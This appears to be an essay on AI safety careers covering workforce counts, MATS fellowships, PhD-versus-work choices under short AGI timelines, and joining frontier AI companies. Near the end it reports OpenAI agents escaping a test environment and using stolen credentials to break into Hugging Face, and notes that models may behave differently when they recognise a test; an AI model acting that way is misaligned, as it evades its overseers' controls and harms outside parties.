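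Safety staff at the largest AI companies are just as hard to count. The 2025 lists included 105 FTEs across OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A few months later, Olson's column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) put the total at about 373 of more than 11,000 staff at those three companies and xAI, according to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*. Around 200 of the 373 were at OpenAI. Replacing the 105 with 373 would bring the whole field to nearly 1,400. But Mentat points out that Olson's total isn't based on a clear definition of safety work, so the two counts may cover different jobs.

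80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* reports that BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, has reached more than 7,000 people, and that nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time AI safety roles. This is even harder to reconcile with the 2025 count of 1,100, because one organisation's former students would make up almost the entire field. BlueDot probably defines a safety role more broadly, and the 2025 count is probably too low.

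No comparable count for 2026 has appeared, and a researcher who reviewed the field's hiring needs that spring called for one. If growth continued at 20–40% a year, the workforce would have risen from 1,100 to roughly 1,300–1,550 by September 2026. This is only an extrapolation, and it has the same gaps as the original count.

### The route through fellowships

Researchers now usually enter the field through a fellowship, which pays newcomers to work on a project under a mentor for a few months. MATS is among the most prestigious. Stanford students started it as a part-time project, and it now runs for 10 to 12 weeks in Berkeley and London. Fellows can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, which about 80% of recent applicants got, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*.

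Getting in is much harder. The same page lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors for the summer of 2026, the largest cohort so far, but doesn't give the number of applicants. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), a separate site that analyses the programme's admissions, reports 2,203 applicants after removing duplicates. Around 600 reached the final stage. About 120 applicants, or roughly one in 18, received offers, and another 63 went on a waiting list.

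*MATS fellow selection* also compares application data with mentors' later ratings of the fellows. Scores on a standard coding test helped predict who got in but had almost no relationship with those ratings. All the application data together explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort. Mentors could rate only the people who got in, which makes any relationship look weaker than it would be among all applicants. Even so, a rejection is weak evidence about whether someone could do the work, so the selection rate doesn't mean that only one in 18 applicants was good enough.

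A rejected applicant who expects advanced AI in 2028 doesn't have time for many more attempts. MATS encourages people to reapply, and it has announced its first autumn cohort as part of a move to three fellowships a year (MATS, 2026), which shortens the wait between attempts.

### What happens to MATS alumni

The best documented survey of MATS alumni, from 2024, covered the first four programmes, held between the winter of 2021–22 and the summer of 2023. Of the alumni surveyed, 72 (46%) responded. MATS reports that 49% of respondents had jobs or internships in AI alignment or control (methods for keeping an AI system safe even if it is misaligned). Another 29% were doing alignment research independently, and 1.4% were working on making AI more capable.

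The first two groups add up to 78% of respondents, or 56 people, but the response rate was only 46%, which implies about 157 alumni in total. The true share could therefore range from 36%, if none of the other alumni stayed in the field, to 90%, if all of them did. It is probably well inside that range, and alumni with a success to report may have been more likely to reply.

Later career data suggest some bias of this kind, at least on one question. In the survey, people with alignment or control jobs outnumbered those in AI capabilities by about 35 to 1. In the comments on *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, someone from MATS put the ratio of safety to capabilities jobs among its alumni at 8 to 1, based on records that follow careers over time, though some alumni may also have changed jobs since 2024.

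In May 2026, MATS (2026) said that 80% of alumni who had finished before 2025 were working in AI safety or security. By December, it said that 75% of those who had finished before 2026 were working in AI alignment, transparency or security. The lower figure may not mean that alumni were leaving, because the second group includes the 2025 fellows, who had less time to find work. MATS gave no response rate for either figure.

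These percentages also don't measure how many people MATS added to the field. MATS asked fellows in its winter 2023–24 cohort what they might have done without the program, and let them choose several answers. Independent alignment research without a mentor was chosen by 24%, and unrelated work at a technology company by 21%. Those who chose independent research might well have ended up in AI safety anyway, though perhaps later or with weaker skills.

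### Many newcomers and few senior staff

Many entrants are still students or have recently graduated. MATS found that 48% of fellows in its winter 2023–24 cohort were studying for a degree, and only 10% had completed a PhD. Among alumni who answered the 2024 survey, 40% had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, 40% had a master's and 20% had a PhD. MATS doesn't require previous experience in AI safety.

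Training programmes also prepare people mostly for research. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate, from two organisations that run such programmes, that about 2,000 people would complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026 and 300 would complete fellowships for other kinds of work. The total is twice the size of the entire workforce in the 2025 count. Some people will complete more than one fellowship, and others will return to a degree. But unless the field is much larger than the count suggests, it can't employ most of the rest straight away.

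Employers have few experienced people to supervise newcomers. Hiring managers say they look for researchers who can work independently, because nobody has time to train the others. According to 80,000 Hours, some experienced staff have to manage people even when they would be more useful doing something else. Organisers are also scarce. The think tank IAPS received thousands of applications for a policy fellowship, but only a few qualified people applied for a job helping to run it.

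MATS has found many more mentors since its first full-scale cohort, according to its *Summer 2022*, *Summer 2025* and other reports.

| MATS cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 | 3.2 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

This is compatible with a shortage of mentors because a MATS mentor makes a much smaller commitment than a manager does. MATS tells fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, and some projects have several mentors. A researcher with a full-time job can do that for a summer, but a junior employee needs far more attention, for years. In the 2024 survey, 72% of alumni called mentorship the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and the mentors who helped least were generally those with little time or little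 experience of mentoring.

Short timelines make this shortage harder to fix because, as MacAskill and Taylor pointed out, they leave no time to train more experienced people. Senior people who expect advanced AI soon may also prefer to spend their remaining time on their own research. As AI systems take over more of junior researchers' work, employers increasingly want people who can decide what is worth doing. The people with business experience whom Todd hoped to recruit could fill some of the gap, though employers say it is hard to find ones who also care about AI risk.

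### What the timing of growth can show

The 2025 count shows technical organisations and their staff growing faster from about 2020, more than two years before the release of ChatGPT. Metaculus forecasts for advanced AI were also moving earlier by then. This fits the idea that shorter timelines drew people into the field, but Anthropic, Redwood Research and MATS all started in 2021 and created places for newcomers, which may also explain the growth. The count's dates are also imprecise, because an organisation that opened in 2021 and did most of its hiring in 2024 appears as growth in 2021.

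Non-technical work sped up around 2023, and academic papers rose sharply in 2023–24. Both changes closely followed the release of ChatGPT, but in those years forecasts of the time until advanced AI were also shortening quickly, and governments were opening their safety institutes. Chatbots may better explain the rise in academic papers. *Whose Safety?* links the growth of research on attacking and safeguarding AI models to the spread of chatbots. AI researchers in general also didn't think human-level AI was close. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the median forecast in the 2023 survey as 2047, which was 24 years away.

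Funding is a third explanation for the growth. Asya's team alone gave more than $150 million in 2025 to fellowships, university groups and other efforts to bring people into the field. 80,000 Hours attributes some of the field's growth to public interest in language models and much of it to deliberate recruitment and training, though it is itself a recruiter and has a stake in that conclusion.

These causes also affect one another. A funder who expects AGI sooner may pay for more fellowships, so a student with no view on timelines could get a place because of the funder's forecast. Delays make the order of events harder to work out, because someone who decided to change career when ChatGPT came out might have joined a fellowship in 2023 and found a job in 2024.

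Application numbers would show changes in interest sooner than headcounts do. When 2,200 people apply for 120 places, a forecast of earlier advanced AI that attracts another thousand applicants changes who gets in but not the size of the cohort. The workforce grows when somebody pays for more places and finds people to supervise them. Application numbers would also need careful interpretation, because MATS (2026) shortened its form for the summer 2026 round so that most people could finish it in an hour or two, which alone could have raised the number of applicants.

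A better opportunity for comparison came on 7 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a post that got 159 million views. Newton (2026) wrote in *The AI safety vibe shift* that it brought the risk of human extinction from AI to the centre of public conversation. MATS had closed applications for its January 2027 programme the day before the post, and was due to open applications for summer 2027 on 17 December. Summer programmes suit students better, so the fairest comparison would be with the summer 2026 round, which closed in January 2026. A large increase in applications would suggest that public alarm brings people into the field. But Christiano and others also shortened their forecasts that autumn, so MATS would still need to ask the new applicants when they expected AGI and whether that was why they had applied.

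## Whether to study first or start work now

Many people who want to work in AI safety are still at university, and forecasts that advanced AI will arrive soon can make finishing a degree seem like a waste of time. What they lose by stopping depends on when they stop. An undergraduate who leaves has no degree to show other employers if AI takes longer than expected, though some universities let students return years later. A graduate who turns down a PhD already has a degree and can apply again the following year. A PhD student who quits keeps their papers and skills, but may have to compete for a new place if they change their mind.

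### What a PhD offers

In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, Gleave recommends a PhD mainly to people who want to become research leads. Research leads come up with ideas, choose which to pursue and decide how to respond to the results. He doesn't think a PhD is the best preparation for most jobs in the field, and he thinks a research engineer, for example, would learn faster on a great team. Gleave has a PhD from Berkeley and runs FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, according to his profile there.

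His main argument is that students get better feedback. Testing an idea can take six months, but an experienced researcher can often tell immediately whether it is promising. A student who brings a supervisor one idea a week gets about 26 opinions in those six months, and can learn the reasoning behind them. PhD students also have funding for several years and often choose their own topics, while companies and nonprofits usually hire junior researchers to work on someone else's agenda.

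*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, by a safety researcher who quit a PhD in Germany, describes PhDs less favourably. Supervisors may know little about a student's topic, and some professors hire students for a fixed project, which removes the freedom Gleave values. Students also lack the computing power to train the largest models, and the researcher had often dropped ideas that seemed to need too much of it. The researcher still called this a medium-sized problem, because universities can study smaller models or build tests for AI systems.

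Another critic, replying to Gleave, thought that many PhDs teach bad research methods and unclear writing, and that almost any other job would be better preparation than a PhD under a bad supervisor. Gleave agreed that students should avoid such supervisors, but said even an ordinary PhD teaches people to compare results with a baseline, repeat experiments and report uncertainty. He often finds that safety researchers with neither a PhD nor close mentoring skip these steps. Both are generalising from people they know, and Gleave concedes that PhD programmes may admit people who would have become good researchers anyway.

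Studying at a US university can also help with immigration. A commenter on Chughtai's *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* (2024) called higher education one of the easiest ways to get long-term US work permission, particularly for junior people. Fewer people now seem to be taking this route. International graduate enrollment fell by 15%, according to *International Student Enrollment Down 9% in Fall 2026* (Alonso, 2026). The number of people on OPT, which lets foreign students work temporarily in the US in their field, fell for the first time in five years.

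### Undergraduates who left

Alice Blair enrolled at MIT in 2023 and left before graduating. "I was concerned I might not be alive to graduate because of AGI," she told Forbes in 2025, as quoted by Landymore in *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*. She became a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and had no plans to return to MIT. Her list of posts shows that she was still publishing a newsletter on machine learning safety in April 2026. Adam Kaufman left Harvard for Redwood Research.

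Blair would normally have graduated in 2027, so leaving gave her about two extra years of full-time work. Those years are useful even if AGI doesn't arrive before her classmates graduate. Not having a degree would be a bigger disadvantage if AGI is decades away and she wants to work in another field. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, told Forbes that AGI was extremely unlikely within five years.

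Nikola Jurkovic stayed at Harvard despite expecting AGI sooner than many of the people who left university. In *College life with short AGI timelines*, Jurkovic recalls a median forecast that AGI was 20 years away in the first year of university and 3 years away in the last. Jurkovic was an international student and needed a degree to stay in the US; an American with the same beliefs would probably have left by the third year.

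Jurkovic therefore tried to spend as little time as possible on coursework, and designed a special degree that freed hundreds of hours for safety research. A 140-hour course takes up 1.4% of a five-year career, at 2,000 working hours a year, but less than 0.2% of a 40-year one. But Jurkovic later regretted skipping more advanced statistics, which proved useful at work.

When friends asked whether to drop out, Jurkovic asked what they would do instead. Jurkovic considered a full-time safety job a good reason to leave and studying alone while looking for work a weaker one, because students can do both while enrolled and avoid a gap in their CV. A commenter on *Dropping out isn't a plan* objected that students rarely choose between university and a particular job. The commenter argued that leaving may be their first chance to decide for themselves how to spend their time, and that they may find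 work they hadn't considered. Another commenter thought many students without a job offer or strong evidence of ability should stay, especially if they liked academic work or needed a US visa.

Students can also spend less time on coursework without dropping out. In *Arguments for and against me dropping out*, a Georgia Tech student who had just finished the first year reported putting about 65% of their full academic effort into the first semester and 40% into the second, and planned about 15% for the third. At 15%, leaving would free much less time than it would for a student working at full effort, but staying would also teach the student less. A commenter suggested an easier degree that took about 15 hours a week, partly in case advanced AI arrives later than expected.

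People who stay in school can still find safety work. Khire, yix and colleagues (2026) report in *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* that their student group placed more than 15 members in AI safety roles that year, though they call the year an outlier.

### Whether more students are leaving

Jurkovic knew of about ten students in Boston who, over three years, had dropped out or taken leave because of AGI, and expected many more to follow. More than 100 students there were considering safety careers, so even among interested students, most had stayed in school.

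Public records are too broad to show such a small trend. According to Harvard College's *Leaves of Absence*, about 235 of its students take leave each year, for reasons that include work and illness. Even if all ten students Jurkovic knew of had been at Harvard, they would account for only about 1.4% of its leaves over three years, and tripling their number would barely change the total.

A survey by Harvard's student newspaper, The Harvard Crimson (2026), found that 6% of respondents in the graduating class had started before 2022 and had therefore taken leave. The survey didn't cover people who never returned, and only 40% of those contacted replied. Long absences were also common before the current concern about AGI. In 2013, the Crimson reported that 682 students were on leave, including some who had left in the 1970s.

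National figures don't show an exodus either. *Preliminary Enrollment Data Shows Slower Growth* (Palmer and Knott, 2026) reports that US undergraduate enrolment was still growing in autumn 2026, though more slowly. *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year* (Quinn, 2026) reports that about 10% fewer people started full-time graduate study in science, engineering and health in 2025 than in 2024. That drop looks more like evidence of an effect at first.

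But the whole fall in total enrolment was among master's students. The number of graduate students in these fields fell by about 21,800, to 796,300, while the number of master's students fell by about 25,000 (5%), to 481,200. The number of other graduate students, mostly on PhDs, must therefore have risen slightly. PhD enrolment changes slowly because PhDs take years, so applications could still have fallen recently. Immigration policy is also a likely cause of the overall decline. Spitalniak (2026), in *Colleges report declines in international enrollment amid federal restrictions*, reports that nearly six in ten US colleges lost foreign graduate students in autumn 2026.

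### Whether a shorter forecast should rule out a PhD

In *How should my timelines influence my career choice?*, a master's student in Amsterdam asked LessWrong readers whether to become an engineer instead of doing a PhD. The student had recently come to think there was a 50% chance of human-level AI within 15 years. The choice seemed to depend partly on whether an engineer in one year would be more valuable than a researcher in five or six.

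That forecast alone was a weak reason to give up on a PhD. If the chance of arrival is the same every year, a 50% chance within 15 years means about a 22% chance in the five and a half years before the student would be ready to work as a researcher. With a median of five years instead of 15, that chance rises to 53%.

Someone who applies to a PhD program in December 2026 would usually start in autumn 2027 and finish around autumn 2032. Kokotajlo's March 2026 forecast gives about a 60% chance that AI matching top experts arrives before then, and he has since moved his dates earlier. Ord's forecast implies roughly a 25% chance that transformative AI arrives before then.

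One reply to the Amsterdam student pointed out that PhD students can contribute to safety while they study. Another suggested applying for both jobs and PhDs, taking a job if offered one, and otherwise starting the PhD while still applying for jobs. Others recommended choosing whichever role the student could do exceptionally well, or whichever would be easier to leave for the other.

The decision depends considerably on how much research a student does during the PhD. Suppose the PhD takes five years, and someone who starts work now has one unit of impact a year until AI makes human work worthless. The table shows how many times greater the graduate's yearly impact would have to be to match that person's total.

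| Years until AI arrives | Student does no useful research during the PhD | Student does half as much useful work as someone with a job |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Can't catch up | Can't catch up |
| 7 | 3.5 times | 2.25 times |
| 10 | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 20 | 1.33 times | 1.17 times |

If all four dates are equally likely, the graduate needs 1.9 times the impact if the PhD produces nothing useful, and about 1.45 times if it produces half as much as a job would. Two thirds of the expected years of work after the PhD come from the 20-year case. The case for a PhD therefore depends mostly on advanced AI arriving late, even for someone who does useful research throughout.

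In the comments on Lawsen's post about PhDs, Todd estimated that a year of work now could be worth 3 to 10 times as much as a year of work a decade from now, because the field is growing. Lawsen replied that someone who does a PhD mainly gives up their least experienced years of work, and that research leads may become more useful as newcomers need direction. The shortage of experienced supervisors in 2026 supports Lawsen's second point, though someone who finishes a PhD in 2032 would not relieve the shortage before then.

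Short timelines weaken the case for a PhD because they leave less time to use the training, and they might also make the training less relevant. Lawsen observed that if AGI comes soon, it will probably come from larger versions of current systems, which are harder to study at a university than at a company.

Another commenter suggested that the shorter timelines are, the better a PhD has to suit someone to be worth doing. This is more useful than a general rule for or against PhDs. In the table, if the expected wait falls from ten years to seven, a student who does half as much useful work as someone with a job needs 2.25 times the impact afterwards to catch up, instead of 1.5 times. Someone with an excellent supervisor and a relevant topic might still manage that, but someone who wants a PhD because they enjoyed their master's thesis probably wouldn't.

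### Applying for both

Chughtai wrote his post for junior safety researchers who had just finished a fellowship and had no firm plans. He argued that they should apply for PhDs even if they weren't sure they wanted one, because if they apply in December, they have until the following September to decide. If they don't apply, they have to wait another year. He estimated that applying takes between a few days and a few weeks of full-time work, plus about $80 per university.

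Having the option of a PhD is worth this small sacrifice, as long as applicants tell potential supervisors about their doubts. Chughtai applied after about a year of safety work, received several good offers and was unsure for months before deciding that a PhD was a good choice.

A PhD can also be a fallback for people who can't get a safety job. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* acknowledges that good programmes are often easier to get into than safety organisations, and a commenter there called a PhD the easiest source of research funding for people who don't already have one. But places are still scarce. A commenter on Chughtai's post said some British AI doctoral centres accept about 10% of applicants, while MATS made offers to roughly one in 18 in summer 2026. The applicants may differ, so these rates don't show which is easier for a particular person to get into.

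A fellowship provides some of the same supervision as a PhD in less time. Gleave thinks most people need at least an hour with a mentor every two weeks, and MATS fellows can expect at least twice that. With its longest extension, MATS lasts about 15 months, while Gleave thinks it takes about five years to become a research lead. A fellow may learn less about developing a research agenda, but could be working in the field before a PhD student finishes their second year.

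### Leaving a PhD partway

The researcher who quit a PhD in Germany had planned from the start to review later whether it was still the right choice. By then, the researcher was unhappy and unproductive, and no longer believed the work would have much effect. Leaving turned out well, and the researcher now thinks many more students should quit. Quitting can feel like failing and letting other people down, so setting a review date in advance makes it easier.

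Chughtai also thinks students should be free to leave for something better, but warns that quitting could upset a supervisor and harm the safety community. Supervisors who repeatedly lose students to safety jobs might become reluctant to take applicants with the same interests. A PhD student who expects to leave after a year should consider this harm, even though it would fall mostly on later applicants.

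### What safety employers ask for

*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* says that AI safety employers care much more about evidence of good work than about degrees. It points out that the heads of interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models) at Google and Anthropic don't have graduate degrees. But Gleave observes that most research leads at the leading companies seem to have PhDs. Both can be true if a PhD is common among leads but not required.

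The 2024 survey of MATS alumni supports the claim that employers don't generally require a PhD. About half of respondents had jobs or internships in alignment or control, but only a fifth had a PhD, so people without one must have held at least about three in five of those positions. The survey doesn't show how many employers prefer a PhD, and the alumni who found positions may have had other strong evidence of ability.

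Requirements also vary by job. Aspiring professors need a PhD, and Chughtai expects government agencies to care more about degrees than small start-ups do, because agencies are often less able to judge technical skill directly. Someone who plans to advise a government in the 2030s may therefore have good reason to study first, even if an AI safety nonprofit would hire them now.

Some people at AI companies go further and tell promising students not to wait. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI researcher suggests dropping out of university for AI*, Noam Brown gave this advice in November 2026 and said people hired before finishing their degrees had performed exceptionally well. But companies rarely hire people without degrees unless they already seem exceptional, so the success of those hires is weak evidence of how an average student would do. The advice was also about working in AI generally,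 not about safety jobs.

### Skills that AI may replace

AI progress changes what people should study and for how long. Spitalniak (2026), in *AI can complete 'almost' all written assignments for MIT undergrads, report says*, reports that an MIT committee wanted teachers to be able to update courses without year-long reviews. A student who begins a degree now could spend years practising tasks that AI already does well.

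An undergraduate due to finish in 2028 asked in *How do I plan my life in a world with rapid AI* whether to drop out or change subject, partly because AI might make it hard to find a programming job. A PhD student replied that degrees may matter more as AI improves, because employers will find it harder to compare applicants using work tests. This argument assumes that universities can still set assessments that AI can't pass for students.

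The effect of AI tools on the Amsterdam student's choice is clearer now than when the student asked. Engineering appealed because it needed less training than research. But Greenblatt reported in early 2026 that AI could often complete very large software tasks if the results were easy to check, so a newcomer can now do much more engineering with little training, but so can everyone else. Deciding which experiments are worth running, the skill Gleave wants PhDs to teach, is harder to check and probably harder to automate, which favours learning it. AI tools may also let people learn it faster. If an experiment takes a week instead of six months, a newcomer at a nonprofit can test 26 ideas in six months instead of one.

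## Whether to join an AI company or work outside one

People ready to work on AI safety can join a frontier AI company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, or work at a nonprofit, university or government body. Those who expect advanced AI soon have a particular reason to choose a company. If AI that can automate AI research arrives in 2028, one of today's leading companies will probably build it. Governments may have passed few relevant laws by then, so the company's staff would decide how to test the system, how to protect it from theft and whether to release it. They would also have better models and more computing power than researchers elsewhere.

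In the August 2024 version of *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), 80,000 Hours staff recommend considering jobs that aim directly at reducing risk, such as safety research, information security and some policy work. They advise against most other jobs at these companies, including sales, fundraising and HR, unless readers trust the leadership enough to want the whole company to succeed.

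### If AI arrives later

Today's leading companies may no longer be ahead if advanced AI is another 10 or 20 years away, as in Forethought's later scenarios. Anthropic was three years old in August 2024, when 80,000 Hours named it a leader alongside OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, so the leader in 2036 could be a company that doesn't exist yet.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that safety work at a company does twice as much good as work outside if that company builds the decisive AI system, and half as much if someone else does. Joining is then better if the company has more than a one in three chance of building it. Someone who gives a leading company a 40% chance if advanced AI arrives in 2028 but only 15% if it arrives in 2040 would therefore join only if they expected early arrival. The date matters less if they can move to whichever company takes the lead, but a new leader might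 be a Chinese company or a government project that wouldn't hire them.

Company decisions would also matter less if governments had another ten years to pass laws, which favours working for a government or a think tank. But a company's practices can spread to its competitors. In 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied its safety measures to how dangerous its models became, and 80,000 Hours thinks this influenced the similar policies that OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote within a year.

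Better access to models is most valuable if advanced AI is near. *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Frazier and Chandar, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers use models months before the public does. AI agents there do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day of human labour. A six-month lead would be a quarter of the remaining time if advanced AI were two years away, but only a fortieth if it were 20 years away. But outsiders may never learn some things, such as how a company trained its models.

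Career capital is a stronger reason to join an AI company when timelines are longer. 80,000 Hours considers these companies among the best places to learn about AI and meet the people who will influence it, and those skills and contacts are useful for longer if advanced AI arrives later. For example, someone could work at a company for three years and then advise a government for ten.

### Whether safety work speeds up AI

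Remmelt Ellen argues in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* (2024) that safety researchers make AI companies more successful. Methods for inspecting and controlling models also help engineers turn them into products, and research on dangerous abilities can give colleagues ideas for building them. A visible safety team may help a company recruit idealistic engineers and win over politicians.

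80,000 Hours accepts part of this. It gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. The method made models easier to control, but it also made them more useful and so arguably sped up the whole field. The organisation still guesses that much alignment research reduces risk overall, but notes that experts disagree about which research does.

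Speeding up AI progress does more damage if advanced AI is already close. Bringing it forward by a month removes about 4% of the remaining time if it is two years away, and 0.4% if it is 20 years away. People who join an AI company because they expect advanced AI soon therefore have more reason than others to worry about speeding up the company's work.

One person's effect may be tiny, however. 80,000 Hours quotes an anonymous expert who points out that around 6,000 researchers had papers at a leading AI conference in 2021. If AI were two years away and progress depended equally on 6,000 people, one more researcher would bring it forward by about three hours. But people don't contribute equally, and an engineer who solves a problem that is holding up a frontier model could save weeks. 80,000 Hours is wary of the expert's argument because people could use it to justify harmful work.

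Slowing down could also make later progress faster and harder to handle if the world's supply of AI chips keeps growing while companies delay. Ellen replies that the supply grows largely because these companies buy so many chips. If that is right, slower companies would also mean fewer chips, and this would be a much weaker reason not to slow down.

A commenter on Ellen's post argued that if safety-minded people turned down jobs at AI companies, the companies would hire people who were less skilled and less worried about the risks. The commenter thought even taking a job making AI more capable was probably good, because managers can dismiss a warning from the safety team more easily than one from an ordinary engineer. 80,000 Hours finds the argument about replacements weak when the work itself is harmful. A company usually offers a job to the person it expects to do it best, so that person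 would probably also do more harm than the next candidate.

Ellen wanted advisers to stop recommending these companies altogether, so that the whole community would withdraw its support. Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the original 80,000 Hours guide, replied that working at one could be the best step for some readers, even in a job outside safety. Another commenter asked whether 80,000 Hours' recommendation improved the companies' reputations. That seems likely, but nobody in the discussion had evidence of how much the recommendation helped the companies.

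### Independence and outside oversight

Employees also lose some independence. Ellen points out that managers can tell safety researchers to do work they never signed up for, and fire them if they refuse. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting that applicants for safety jobs try other roles. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to promise not to criticise it, and stopped only after a public outcry. Miles Brundage gave limits on publishing as one reason for leaving OpenAI, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

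Employees of AI companies may start to see the risks as their colleagues do, and being paid in company shares can make it hard to leave. Governments and independent testers may be reluctant to hire someone who still owns those shares. 80,000 Hours advises employees to keep friends outside the company, save enough money to quit, and keep checking whether their work does harm.

80000_Hours and Koehler (2024) said they had revised their guide to be more cautious because events over the previous year had made them more worried about work at AI companies. Many forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive had moved earlier over the same period, which alone would have favored joining these companies.

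Frazier and Chandar decided to stay in academia partly because they think society could lose the expertise it needs to govern AI. A recent incident shows why outside experts matter and how much they depend on the companies. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, ABC News, 2026). OpenAI gave information to two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research. But Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to OpenAI about press reports that the company had set the terms of the groups' audit and provided data on only one week of the operation.

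An outsider can be free to criticise a company but lack the information to do it well. Laws could force companies to share data, but if advanced AI arrives in two years, there may be no time to pass them. Employees who arrange access for outside testers could then be as important as the testers.

### Whether researchers can influence their employers

Some people join an AI company mainly to influence its decisions. An essay published in early 2026 argued that they will soon lose whatever influence they have. Companies listen to researchers because researchers are scarce and could leave, but the threat of leaving weakens as AI takes over their work. If AI could do 40% of a junior researcher's work without taking up any of the researcher's time, three junior researchers could do the work of five. The writer thought safety researchers might remain scarce for only another 12–18 months, until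 sometime in 2027.

The essay also gave a reason the shortage might last longer. AI models can behave differently when they recognise a test, so companies can't simply trust models to check one another. The writer therefore expected people to stay involved in safety research. If that's right, companies could replace many junior researchers and still struggle to find people who can judge the results.

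Some readers objected that safety researchers never had much influence. One suggested that companies fund safety research mainly to please the star researchers who make their AI more capable and might prefer to work somewhere that takes safety seriously. On this view, automating safety work would change little. Influence would disappear when AI replaced the star researchers, and by then it would be too late to make AI safe. Another reader firmly disagreed that safety researchers have no influence.

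Past disputes suggest that large groups of employees have real power, but that safety researchers have much less on their own. OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. He returned after employees threatened to leave, and most of the board was replaced. The threat also helped remove board members who had focused on AGI safety. When many safety researchers left OpenAI the following year, the company dissolved the team that worked on controlling superintelligence.

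In early 2026, hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic's refusal to let the US military use its AI for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government still labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and OpenAI got the contract. The letter may still have affected the contract's terms, but a technical dispute about safety tests would probably not attract more support from employees.

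A new safety researcher should therefore be cautious about joining a company mainly to change its direction. 80,000 Hours also advises against making this a major reason to join. The case for joining is stronger for someone who will help decide whether to release models, or whose research the company will use whatever its leaders think of the risks.

### Why people have left AI companies

Expecting AGI soon can also make people leave. Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in April 2024, said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people working on AGI safety there remained by August. He couldn't speak for everyone who had left, but suspected that they shared his view that OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI and wasn't ready for it. Jan Leike, who had helped lead work on controlling superintelligence, complained that safety had become less important than products.

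Kokotajlo thought he had learned useful things at OpenAI and probably made a positive difference there, so he didn't regret joining, but he did regret not leaving sooner. For him, a short timeline was a reason to work there only while he thought the company might prepare properly.

Several more people left AI companies in February 2026, but none of the reasons that CNN reported concerned when AGI would arrive:

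| Person | What happened | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | Resigned as head of the Safeguards Research team | Gave no specific reason, but warned that "the world is in peril" and described how hard it was to act on the group's values |
| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI | Resigned as a researcher | Objected to OpenAI's advertising plans and warned that ChatGPT could manipulate users |
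| Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI | Lost her job as a safety executive | OpenAI accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denied; she had opposed an "adult mode" for ChatGPT |
| Two cofounders of xAI | Left within 24 hours of each other | Unclear; Elon Musk said xAI had reorganised and parted with some people |

Sharma's warning is compatible with a short timeline, but also with many other worries about the world. OpenAI said Beiermeister's dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

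The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had also dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). On 9 October, OpenAI said it had fired them for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found that they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the decision was not about safety concerns or speaking out.

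The researchers disputed this in posts and a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, ABC News reported. Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face incident, but gave him no further details. He said talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

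OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information it thinks the three researchers mishandled, so outsiders can't tell whose account is right. The dispute was about confidentiality, safety and outside oversight, and neither side cited AI timelines, but it matters to anyone who plans to join an AI company and help outside testers. The researchers feared that the way OpenAI communicated about their dismissals would discourage other staff from speaking openly about safety.

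### Why AI scientists leave universities

Many academics moved to AI companies when most forecasts put AGI decades away, which suggests that short timelines weren't the main reason people joined. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked the papers of 42,000 AI researchers to US Census Bureau records of their jobs and pay between 2001 and 2021. It counted people as AI researchers if they had published more papers on AI or a closely related subject than on any other. The share of these researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019.

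The share of AI researchers who left universities for industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% during the 2010s and early 2020s. At the higher rate, about 29% would leave within ten years, before subtracting those who returned. Researchers under 40 were more likely to leave. Their yearly rate rose from about 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in 2021, and after 2017 the increase came entirely from moves to large, established companies. About 70% of those who left were still in industry five years later.

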